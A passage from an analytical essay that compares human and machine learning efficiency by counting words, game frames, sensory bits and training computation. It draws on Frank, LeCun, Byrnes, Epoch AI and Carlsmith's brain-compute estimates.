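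Models trained at this scale largely lack the ability to learn from their prompts. The organisers of the third edition considered putting test questions to the models in a prompt, with no further training for each test, but concluded that so little text doesn't make this ability robust. They cite research showing that the internal circuits for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A billion words is about 1.5 billion tokens. The quick learning that Knoche admires in frontier models therefore seems to come from a large amount of training.

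### Word learning that speeds up

Children become quick learners much earlier. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. He measures this change in 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. At least three times over several months, their parents had filled in a checklist of the words each child said.

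In Frank's model, a child's chance of saying a word depends on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty. Ability grows with the logarithm of age, multiplied by a number κ (kappa), so that

odds of saying a word ∝ age^κ

If every hour of speech contributed equally to learning, κ would be 1, and a child who was 10% older would have 10% better odds of saying any given word. The fitted values range from 10.6 to 13.3, so being 10% older multiplies the odds by 2.7 to 3.6. Forcing κ to equal 1 gives absurd results, such as children not saying some toddler words until age 21.

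Frank then trained GPT-2-small, a network of 124 million parameters, on 24 million words of conversation with children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how predictable each of several hundred common words became during training. The equivalent of κ was around 1, meaning no acceleration. Because the network read the same text up to 20 times, he also trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words, and again saw no acceleration. The part of the models' error that training could remove was proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of what remained.

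The difference is too large to be a statistical artifact, since the children's values were still far higher when Frank estimated them with the method used for the models. The cause is much less clear. The formula measures time by age, so any improvement between ages one and three counts as acceleration, including better memory, faster hearing and better control of the tongue. Parents also report which words a child says, whereas the models only had to predict a word. Frank acknowledges that the checklists mix vocabulary with the ability to speak, and that he fitted curves without testing a cause. He suggests that children may also get better at learning words by using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

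The models may not have trained for long enough to do the same. Twenty passes over 47 million tokens is 940 million tokens, less than half the amount at which the circuits for learning from a prompt begin to form. At Frank's rate, a three-year-old has heard about 20 million words, or 30 million tokens at 1.5 per word. If a preschooler's quick word learning and a model's learning from a prompt are comparable skills, the model needs 80 to 170 times as much language as the child has heard to begin acquiring its skill. The child still needs less language, but the gap is hundreds of times smaller than the usual one. The true gap is likely larger, because a model probably needs much more text than that to match a preschooler.

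### Frames, actions and hours of play

In games, the unit can be a frame of video, an action, a whole game or an hour of play. Atari 100k, a standard test of data efficiency, allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. Each action is held for four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames per game, or about 1 hour and 50 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. Comparing one program's frames with another's actions therefore gives a result that is wrong by a factor of four.

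Researchers score each game on a scale that runs from random play to human play:

normalised score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43 across the games, where 1 is the human level. The human scores come from a professional tester who practiced each game for about two hours, so the ratio of machine to human playing time is roughly 1. However, the tester also had a lifetime of prior knowledge about things such as ladders and monsters.

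A few huge wins inflate the program's mean. In Demon Attack, the program scores about 23,000 against the tester's 2,000. By Knoche's count, it beats the tester in 15 of the 26 games, but some of its losses are just as lopsided. In Private Eye, it gets 100 points, while the tester got about 70,000. On nine of the games, no deep-learning program in the comparison beats the tester. Most of these nine require a player to search a large maze, or to do many things correctly before getting any reward. The claim that machines now learn Atari games as fast as people is therefore true of a typical game in the set but badly wrong about some of the others.

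### Experience inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play partly by simulating moves outside the game. As it plays, it trains a network to predict the results of each action. Before each move, it picks a few possible actions, uses the network to simulate what would follow, and runs more simulations on the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old moves with the improved network to find better actions.

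If a program that learned from 100,000 real steps also ran 32 simulated steps for each one, it would have 3.2 million simulated steps. Counting both kinds would multiply its data by 33 and turn rough equality with the human tester into a large disadvantage. The choice of what to count matters even more for Dreamer 4, a program that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and practised only inside its own simulation of the game. Counting only real interactions with the game would give it zero data and make it infinitely more efficient than any person, so the 2,500 hours of recordings are a more sensible count.

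Knoche thinks that learning of this kind explains part of the human advantage, since the brain probably also plans and practises in a model of the world. On that view, a machine's imagined experience should be left out of the count, just as a person's daydreams are. Byrnes disagrees, using the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900, Byrnes says he would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about how such systems learn.

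Byrnes also argues that human imagination takes the place of real experience and doesn't add to the total, because a person who plays chess in their head or relives an embarrassing memory has mostly stopped paying attention to the world. A machine, by contrast, can imagine as much as its chips allow. A commenter suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible.

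Some arithmetic supports him. At ten minutes a game, 40 million games would take about 760 years of nonstop play. A person would have to imagine games at 38 times the speed of real play, day and night from birth, to reach that number by age 20. Unconscious simulation could therefore come close to AlphaZero's practice only if it were both very fast and nearly constant.

Byrnes accepts that imagined experience need not be counted for practical purposes. A company whose robot breaks when it falls wants to know how many real falls it must pay for, and a method that replaces most of them with simulated ones is an improvement. His argument for counting imagined experience is stronger when the question is whether the machine learns as efficiently as a person. A fair comparison then reports the machine's real and imagined steps separately, alongside the most imagined steps a person could have fitted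 into the same years.

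## Counting sensory experience in bits

Language is a tiny part of what a child takes in. At about five characters per word and one bit per character, a 12-year-old who has heard 81 million words, a middle estimate, has received roughly 400 million bits of language. The child's optic nerves probably carry as many bits in half a minute.

A bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal's raw bit count is the number of binary digits needed to store it uncompressed, and its compressed count is the number left after removing everything predictable from the rest of the signal. Storing a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 raw bits. But English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so a four-character token holds about 4 bits after compression.

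The most common error in comparing human and machine learning is failing to convert a model's tokens and a child's sensory bits to the same unit, or counting raw data for one and compressed data for the other. Depending on how the data is counted, the same child has received thousands of times more data than a language model or tens of thousands of times less.

### LeCun's calculation

The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he first made it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, assumed that a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, a byte being eight bits:

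10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish that much text. For the child, LeCun multiplied the number of fibres in the two optic nerves by the data each carries and by the waking time in the first four years:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child's total is 57 times the model's, which LeCun rounded to 50. At that rate, a child's total passes the model's in less than 300 waking hours, or about a month.

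By June 2026, LeCun had revised both estimates. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) put the text at 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each and the optic nerve at one byte per fibre per second. Both totals then come to about 10^14 bytes. The ratio fell from 57 to 1.3, mostly because he cut the rate per fibre tenfold. He made the same comparison at the RAISE Summit in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

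LeCun's argument that training on text alone will not produce human-like intelligence depends on the claim that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling the world. It can't depend much on the ratio, because he drew the same conclusion from both versions.

The calculation also seems to conflict with LeCun's view that people learn faster than machines. If a child needs more data than a language model to become intelligent, the child is the less data-efficient learner. His evidence for fast human learning is that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but that figure counts only from the first lesson, while his optic-nerve calculation counts from birth.

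### Correcting the numbers

The least reliable figure in the 2024 version is the rate per fibre. Each fibre belongs to a retinal ganglion cell, which sends electrical pulses from the eye to the brain. In *How much the eye tells the brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues used an array of electrodes to record these pulses from guinea pig retinas while showing them movement in natural scenes. They calculated the average information rate for seven types of cell, which ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second.

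A human retina has about a million ganglion cells. If each sends 10 bits a second, the retina sends 10 million bits a second, which Kram (2006), in *Penn Researchers Calculate How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, compares to an Ethernet connection. LeCun originally assumed 10 bytes a second per cell, or 80 bits, which is eight times this estimate. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* points out the discrepancy by comparing his total of 20 megabytes a second with an online estimate of 8.75 megabits a second per eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes. His later figure of one byte a second per cell is close to the 10-bit estimate.

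LeCun also counts the two eyes as two separate sources, though they see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds 20% to the information from the first, the total is 12 million bits a second. The 20% is a guess, but the second eye adds between 0% and 100%, so a better figure could raise the total by a factor of 1.7 at most.

The remaining changes bring the comparison up to age 12 and the text up to date. LeCun's 16,000 hours work out at 11 waking hours a day. Older children sleep less, so 200 million seconds, or about 12.7 hours a day, is a reasonable allowance for 12 years:

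12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

For text, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens take up 6.4 × 10^14 bits at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^14 at 4 bits each. The table shows the effect of the changes one at a time, using 200 million seconds throughout.

| Calculation to age 12 | Child's visual bits | Model's text bits | Child ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 rates and text | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 200 |
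| 10 bits per fibre per second instead of 80 | 4.0 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 25 |
| Second eye adds 20% instead of 100% | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10^15 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 4 |
| Text compressed to 4 bits per token | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 15 |

The child still receives more data than the model, by a factor of 4 or 15, so R_model / R_person is about 0.27 or 0.07. If both had reached the same skill, the model would be the more data-efficient learner.

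The factor of 15 is the fairer of the two. Koch and colleagues measured rates of information, not of stored digits, so their figures should be compared with compressed text. But 15 is probably too high. Multiplying one cell's rate by a million assumes that every cell carries different information, when neighbouring cells often respond to the same object. It also counts repeated sights, such as the same bedroom wall every morning, as new information.

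The rate per cell is also uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews measurements from nonhuman cells that range from under 2 bits per second, in rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 in one group of guinea pig cells. With rates of 2 and 21, the calculation gives the child between 3 and 32 times as many bits as the compressed text.

### From the eye to behaviour

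The bit rate of vision depends on where it is measured. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's internally generated activity, estimates that about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, 10^6 leave it through the optic nerve, and 10^4 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. It estimates that 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a person's overall throughput, measured in behaviour, is about 10 bits a second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* contrasts those 10 bits with the 8 million a second of a high-quality YouTube stream, and quotes Zheng as saying she didn't believe the result at first.

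| Where one measures | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Multiple of compressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 2 × 10^18 | 12,500 |
| The senses, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | 10^9 | 2 × 10^17 | 1,250 |
| Optic nerves, from Koch and colleagues' rates | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 |
| Optic nerves, in *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.25 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 | 1/80 |
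| Conscious awareness | 100 | 2 × 10^10 | 1/8,000 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/80,000 |

The choice of row changes the answer by a factor of a billion. The optic nerve is the best place to measure for a comparison with training text. Measuring any earlier would include light that the retina doesn't transmit, which the brain can't learn from. Measuring later would count only what the brain keeps after processing its input, whereas a language model's token count includes the much larger share of its text that the model discards during processing.

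The two estimates for the optic nerve differ by a factor of 12. The lower estimate allows at most one bit per fibre per second, but all the measured cells sent more than that, even the rabbit cells responding to spots. The higher estimate therefore deserves more weight.

### What ten bits a second measures

The behavioural figure reverses the comparison. Ten bits a second for 200 million seconds is 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes, and the compressed text is 80,000 times larger. But the figure measures what people do, not what they can learn from, so it does not show that people learn from very little data.

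*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate is the amount of uncertainty about a task's result that a person removes each second through actions that could affect that result. A typist who produces ten characters a second, at one bit of information each, works at 10 bits a second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder, blinking and unrelated twitches do not count.

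By this measure, a child watching a magic show in silence produces almost nothing, however much there is to see. Babies are a clearer case. LeCun notes that a two-month-old can't move objects but can learn that the world has three dimensions from how its view shifts. Most infants have learned about gravity by around nine months, without needing any skilled behaviour to do so. Psychologists test this by showing infants a toy car that seems to float in the air, which surprises a ten-month-old but hardly interests a six-month-old.

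Zheng and Meister's survey also covers perception and memory, where people manage around 10 bits a second. The figure may therefore reflect how fast a person can deliberately memorise facts and report them later. It is a poor estimate of the limit on learning to see, because people do that without having to report what they have learned.

The 10 bits measure human output, so a fair comparison would use machine output. The nearest equivalent is the text that a model writes while practising. At 4 bits per token, the 500 billion tokens in the earlier reinforcement learning example come to 2 × 10^12 bits, a thousand times the 12-year-old's total. This ratio compares how much the two learners practised, not how much they saw or read.

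### Treating both sides alike

A comparison should use raw sizes for both sides or compressed sizes for both, because compression shrinks pictures far more than text. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, nearly 190 times the rate Caltech Magazine gives for streaming video. Compressing text from 16 bits per token to 4 shrinks it only fourfold.

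If Zheng and Meister's billion bits a second is the raw figure for the senses, the child has about 310 times as much raw data as the stored text. The ratio is 15 if both sides are compressed, 1,250 if only the text is, and 4 if only the vision is. LeCun's 2026 version in effect compares compressed vision with uncompressed text, because one byte per fibre is close to a measured information rate, while three bytes per token is a storage size.

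A compressed count is usually the better choice because a raw one depends on the recording equipment. Filming the same wall with twice as many pixels doubles the raw bits without showing anything new. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post from 2023, shows how far this can go. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* divides the training text of Llama 65B, an earlier Meta model, by the waking seconds in a child's first three years:

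1.4 trillion tokens × 16 bits ÷ 47.3 million seconds ≈ 474,000 bits per second

Any child who takes in more than that has received more data than the model. The post then estimates that the eyes take in 26 billion bits a second, by multiplying 576 megapixels by 23 bits of colour and by two eyes. That is about 2,200 times the 12 million bits a second that the optic nerves seem to carry. The lower rate is still 25 times the threshold, so the conclusion holds, but the post overstates the child's advantage.

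There is a serious argument against compressing sensory data before counting its bits. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objects that language is already compressed and may hold more knowledge per byte than vision does. LeCun answers that intelligence needs some contact with a physical or simulated reality, which is much richer than language can express. In Zurich, he added that redundancy is useful because a system that learns by predicting parts of its input can learn nothing if no part predicts another. He is right about that, and a compressed count misses it. But text is redundant too, as the blog post points out. Seeing the same view for many more hours also teaches a learner very little, and LeCun concedes that there can be too much redundancy.

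The machine's count must also include any pictures and video it trains on. LeCun's comparison uses a model trained only on text, but many current models also train on images. V-JEPA 2, a Meta system built on LeCun's approach, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the summary quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down.

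A 12-year-old has been awake for about 56,000 hours, so V-JEPA 2 had 18 times as much viewing time. At the bit rate of a good YouTube stream, its video would amount to 2.9 × 10^16 bits, or 12 times the child's visual total. The true figure is probably lower, since developers usually shrink video frames before training on them. Measured in hours, the child is still much more data-efficient, because any 12-year-old can do far more with objects than pick them up and put them down. The child receives more data only in comparison with models that learn from text alone.

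### People born blind or deafblind

Byrnes argues that the quantity of sensory data does not explain human intelligence, because people who receive much less of it are not much less intelligent. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet he says people born blind or deafblind are basically as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need a missing sense.

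Suppose vision's 2.4 × 10^15 bits are 99% of a sighted child's total, which is about 15 times the size of the compressed text. A child born blind would receive about 2.4 × 10^13 bits from the other senses, and the text would be nearly seven times that size. For a deafblind child, with half a percent of the sighted total, the text would be 13 times larger. Blindness would therefore cut a child's sensory bits by a factor of 100, but it has little effect on general intelligence. On these numbers, general intelligence can't depend on most sensory bits.

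Byrnes says that he didn't double-check his percentages and that people dispute how to calculate them. The main doubt is about touch, for which the 2023 blog post counts 4 million receptors at one bit each. If each sent its bit once a second, a blind child would receive 8 × 10^14 bits by age 12, still five times as many as in the compressed text. But counting receptors overstates touch, just as counting pixels overstates vision, because the brain receives only what the nerves carry.

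The evidence from people blind from birth is stronger than the evidence from deafblind people, many of whom could see or hear when they were very young. Helen Keller lost both senses at 19 months. At 11 waking hours a day, her eyes would have sent her brain about 2.7 × 10^14 bits by then, more than the whole compressed text corpus. Her achievements show that a person can do without most of a lifetime's visual data, but not that she could have done without the first year and a half.

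### Word meanings and other explanations

The usual reply is that sensory experience matters because it helps children learn what words mean. A toddler who has drunk from cups for a year already knows what a cup is for and what happens when one tips over, and only has to learn its name. A text-only model has to infer all of that from the text in which the word appears. On this view, comparing the two by word count alone is unfair to the model, because the child learned much of what words mean before learning the words themselves.

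This is compatible with the evidence from blindness. A blind child also drinks from cups, and can learn what they are by touch, which takes in far fewer bits than sight. So some contact with the world may be very valuable even if the volume of data isn't. That supports LeCun's view that intelligence needs grounding, meaning a link between words or ideas and experience of the things they refer to, but it undermines his argument for that view from the byte count. A modest amount of the right experience might give a model what it lacks, which a thousandfold increase in video wouldn't necessarily do.

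*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives grounding as one of several explanations for why children need so much less language than models, along with innate knowledge and social interaction. Social interaction changes the language itself, because adults simplify what they say to children. Children also take part in the conversation, while a model in pretraining reads text by strangers and can't ask about it.

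Counting sensory bits tests none of these explanations directly. A parent naming the toy in a child's hand counts the same as an equal number of bits from passing traffic. Frank supports the social explanation by noting that developers train newer models on human feedback, which probably explains why products such as ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation. This is weak evidence about data efficiency because the models get the feedback after pretraining on the full corpus. The feedback may improve how they use their knowledge without reducing the amount of text they needed to acquire it.

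Frank also suspects that part of the gap comes from differences in how models and children are tested. Researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap to remain if the tests were matched, because adults can pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language than the models have.

Researchers could measure how much grounding contributes by training otherwise identical models on as many words as a child hears, with and without as much sensory experience as a child gets. Frank says that existing collections of such experience are too small and record only sight and language. The BabyLM entries that added pictures without much success don't answer the question either, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling real objects. Blind children offer another test. If seeing things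 reduces the number of words a child needs to hear, blind children should need more words than sighted children to reach the same vocabulary.

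## Counting computation

Two learners who read the same sentence use the same amount of data, but they can do very different amounts of computation on it. Anyone who knows a language model's size and the length of its training can estimate its total FLOP with a one-line calculation, but the total for a brain is far less certain.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition. When the network processes a token, in what is called the forward pass, it multiplies each incoming signal by the parameter on that connection and adds the product to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a network with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

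Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error. At each connection, the software calculates how a change in the parameter would affect the error, and also how a change in the incoming signal would, which it needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4N. For D tokens of training text:

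training FLOP ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule and explains when it fails. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and the omitted part grows with the length of the passage. As a fraction of 2N, it is roughly the passage's length in tokens divided by 12 times the network's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For a width of 8,000, the omitted part is about 1% of 2N with passages of 1,000 tokens, a third with 32,000, and ten times 2N with a million.

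The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward work is also approximate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at 1:1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to correct. The ratio can rise to 3:1 if the software updates the parameters after very few examples, because the updates then take a significant share of the work. This increase hardly affects large language models, which process millions of tokens between updates.

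A more serious mistake is to use the wrong N. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those active parameters do any work. For the large K2 model, N is the 23 billion active parameters and D is 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 375 billion parameters would give 3.8 × 10^25, which is 16 times too high.

### Reinforcement learning

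The rule applies when the model learns from text somebody else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its own attempts, which takes another 2N per token. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), trains the model to favour the better of several attempts at each task. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 2N for writing a token, 6N for learning from it, and 2N for running a second, unchanging copy of the model that keeps the first from drifting too far. The total is 10N per token, or 8N without the second copy. If the software recalculates the probabilities of the original attempts in a separate pass, the 10N total rises to 12N.

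These figures assume that the model learns from everything it writes. But when every attempt at a task gets the same score, the software may discard them all because none is better than the others. In a run that *Divergent Paths* (2026) analyses, generating the attempts took 89% of the computation and learning from them took 11%. If generating takes 2N per token and learning takes 6N, the model learned from only about 4% as many tokens as it processed while making its attempts. The whole run used about 2.2N per token processed, so the 6N rule would have overestimated its computation by a factor of 2.7. For a run that learns from everything at 10N per token, the same rule would underestimate the computation by 40%.

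The 500 billion tokens of practice assumed in an earlier example would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 10N with K2's active parameters, or 5% of the computation used in the main training. The share can be much larger. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total computation grew. The exact percentages may not apply to large models, but a developer who follows the same pattern will use a good deal of computation that a count of pretraining tokens leaves out.

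### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways for outsiders to estimate a model's training computation.

The first method is to count operations, which works when a developer has published N and D. Meta trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's list of large models.

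The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In large training runs, it is usually 30 to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

The third method estimates a model's training computation from its test scores, using other models whose training computation is known. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for one DeepSeek model was 4.6 times too high. Such estimates can't be used to measure learning efficiency, because comparing a model's skill with computation inferred from that skill only recovers what the estimator assumed about efficiency.

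Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 systems, labels its records by uncertainty. A "confident" figure should be accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 30.

The largest known run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some newer models have probably passed it. A calculation on the forum LessWrong, in *My picture of the present in AI*, supposes that Anthropic trained its Mythos model for three months on the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips:

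200,000 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same total and says it is "probably Mythos 5". But the number of chips and the length of the run are guesses. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the record for training computation has grown at that rate since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it would be about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026.

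The calculation for Mythos also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers than the 16-bit arithmetic common in earlier models. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from developers using lower-precision operations.

The largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, although this counts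 only the final runs, not experiments. Comparing a person with the largest training run therefore tends to understate how efficiently machines can learn.

### Inferring a rate for the brain

Nobody can count a brain's operations directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead uses four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

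Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. Neurons signal to one another through synapses, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second.

In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated:

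10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons to determine whether it fires, which gives the same range. He thinks the changes that store what a person learns probably fit within that range too, partly because many of them happen slowly, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

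Many older estimates assumed that each neuron spikes about 100 times a second, which would raise the total by a factor of 100 or more. Carlsmith rejects that figure mainly because a 2003 study calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a program that does the job of one part of the brain. One image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them. If a program needed 100 times as much computation to classify images as well as a person, and the task used between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would perform the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith describes his inputs as "very made-up".

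The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Given that minimum, even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP, so this isn't a strict upper limit for it. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information, and assumes that similar speeds imply similar computing power. Carlsmith mentions estimates of this kind but hasn't checked them.

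| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | A simple account of the retina, which detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
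| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one 2017 chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and he puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. The methods leave a lot of uncertainty even for the retina alone, where the higher of the two estimates is up to 100 million times the lower.

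### Imitating a single neuron

The main challenge to the mechanistic range is research suggesting that neurons are far more complicated than the range allows. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict its spikes to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so that receptor accounted for much of the complexity.

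Carlsmith says a 2020 version of this work could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which is 10,000 times the highest figure he allows for a neuron.

There are good reasons to doubt that a brain needs this much computation. The experiment found a network that could imitate the neuron, but didn't rule out a program that could do so with fewer operations. It also aimed to reproduce the exact spikes of a single cell. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program might match what a large group does without copying each cell. The same approach would badly overestimate the power of a computer chip, since simulating the voltage in every transistor takes far more operations than the chip performs.

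The brain's energy use also casts doubt on the estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s. On 20 watts, roughly the brain's power, an ideal computer could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or about 10^19 with current designs for digital multiplication. A brain equivalent to 10^21 FLOP/s would therefore have to work near the limits of physics or compute in a way that FLOP describe badly. Either is possible, but 10^21 FLOP/s looks more like what an inefficient imitation of the brain would need than a good estimate of what thinking requires.

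### Twenty years of brain computation

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so the central estimate for a person's first twenty years is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The mechanistic range gives totals from 6.3 × 10^21 to 6.3 × 10^25. The table shows three training totals divided by the brain's total at each rate. It also includes the rate implied by the single-neuron research.

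| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Brain's total (FLOP) | K2, 2.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | Mythos, 1.3 × 10^27 (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 370 | 79,000 | 210,000 |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 | 790 | 2,100 |
| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1/27 | 8 | 21 |
| 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 1/270,000 | 1/1,300 | 1/490 |

On the central estimate, xAI used about 800 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as a brain performs in twenty years. Within the mechanistic range, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to about 80,000, so the person uses less computation across the whole range. The uncertainty about the brain affects the ratio far more than the choice between Grok 4 and Mythos, or whether to count sleep, which would change the brain's total by about a third. Training K2 took about a two-hundredth as much computation as training Grok 4, so it could have taken either more or less than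 the brain performs in twenty years.

The result changes when the comparison accounts for the breadth of the machine's knowledge. The thousand specialists imagined earlier each have a twenty-year upbringing and ten years of work. At 10^15 FLOP/s, their brains would perform about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's training total. If one childhood is counted for all of them, their total falls to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's is 1.6 times as large. If the assumed brain rate and number of specialists are about right, the machine is roughly as efficient as the specialists.

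### Running a mind and training one

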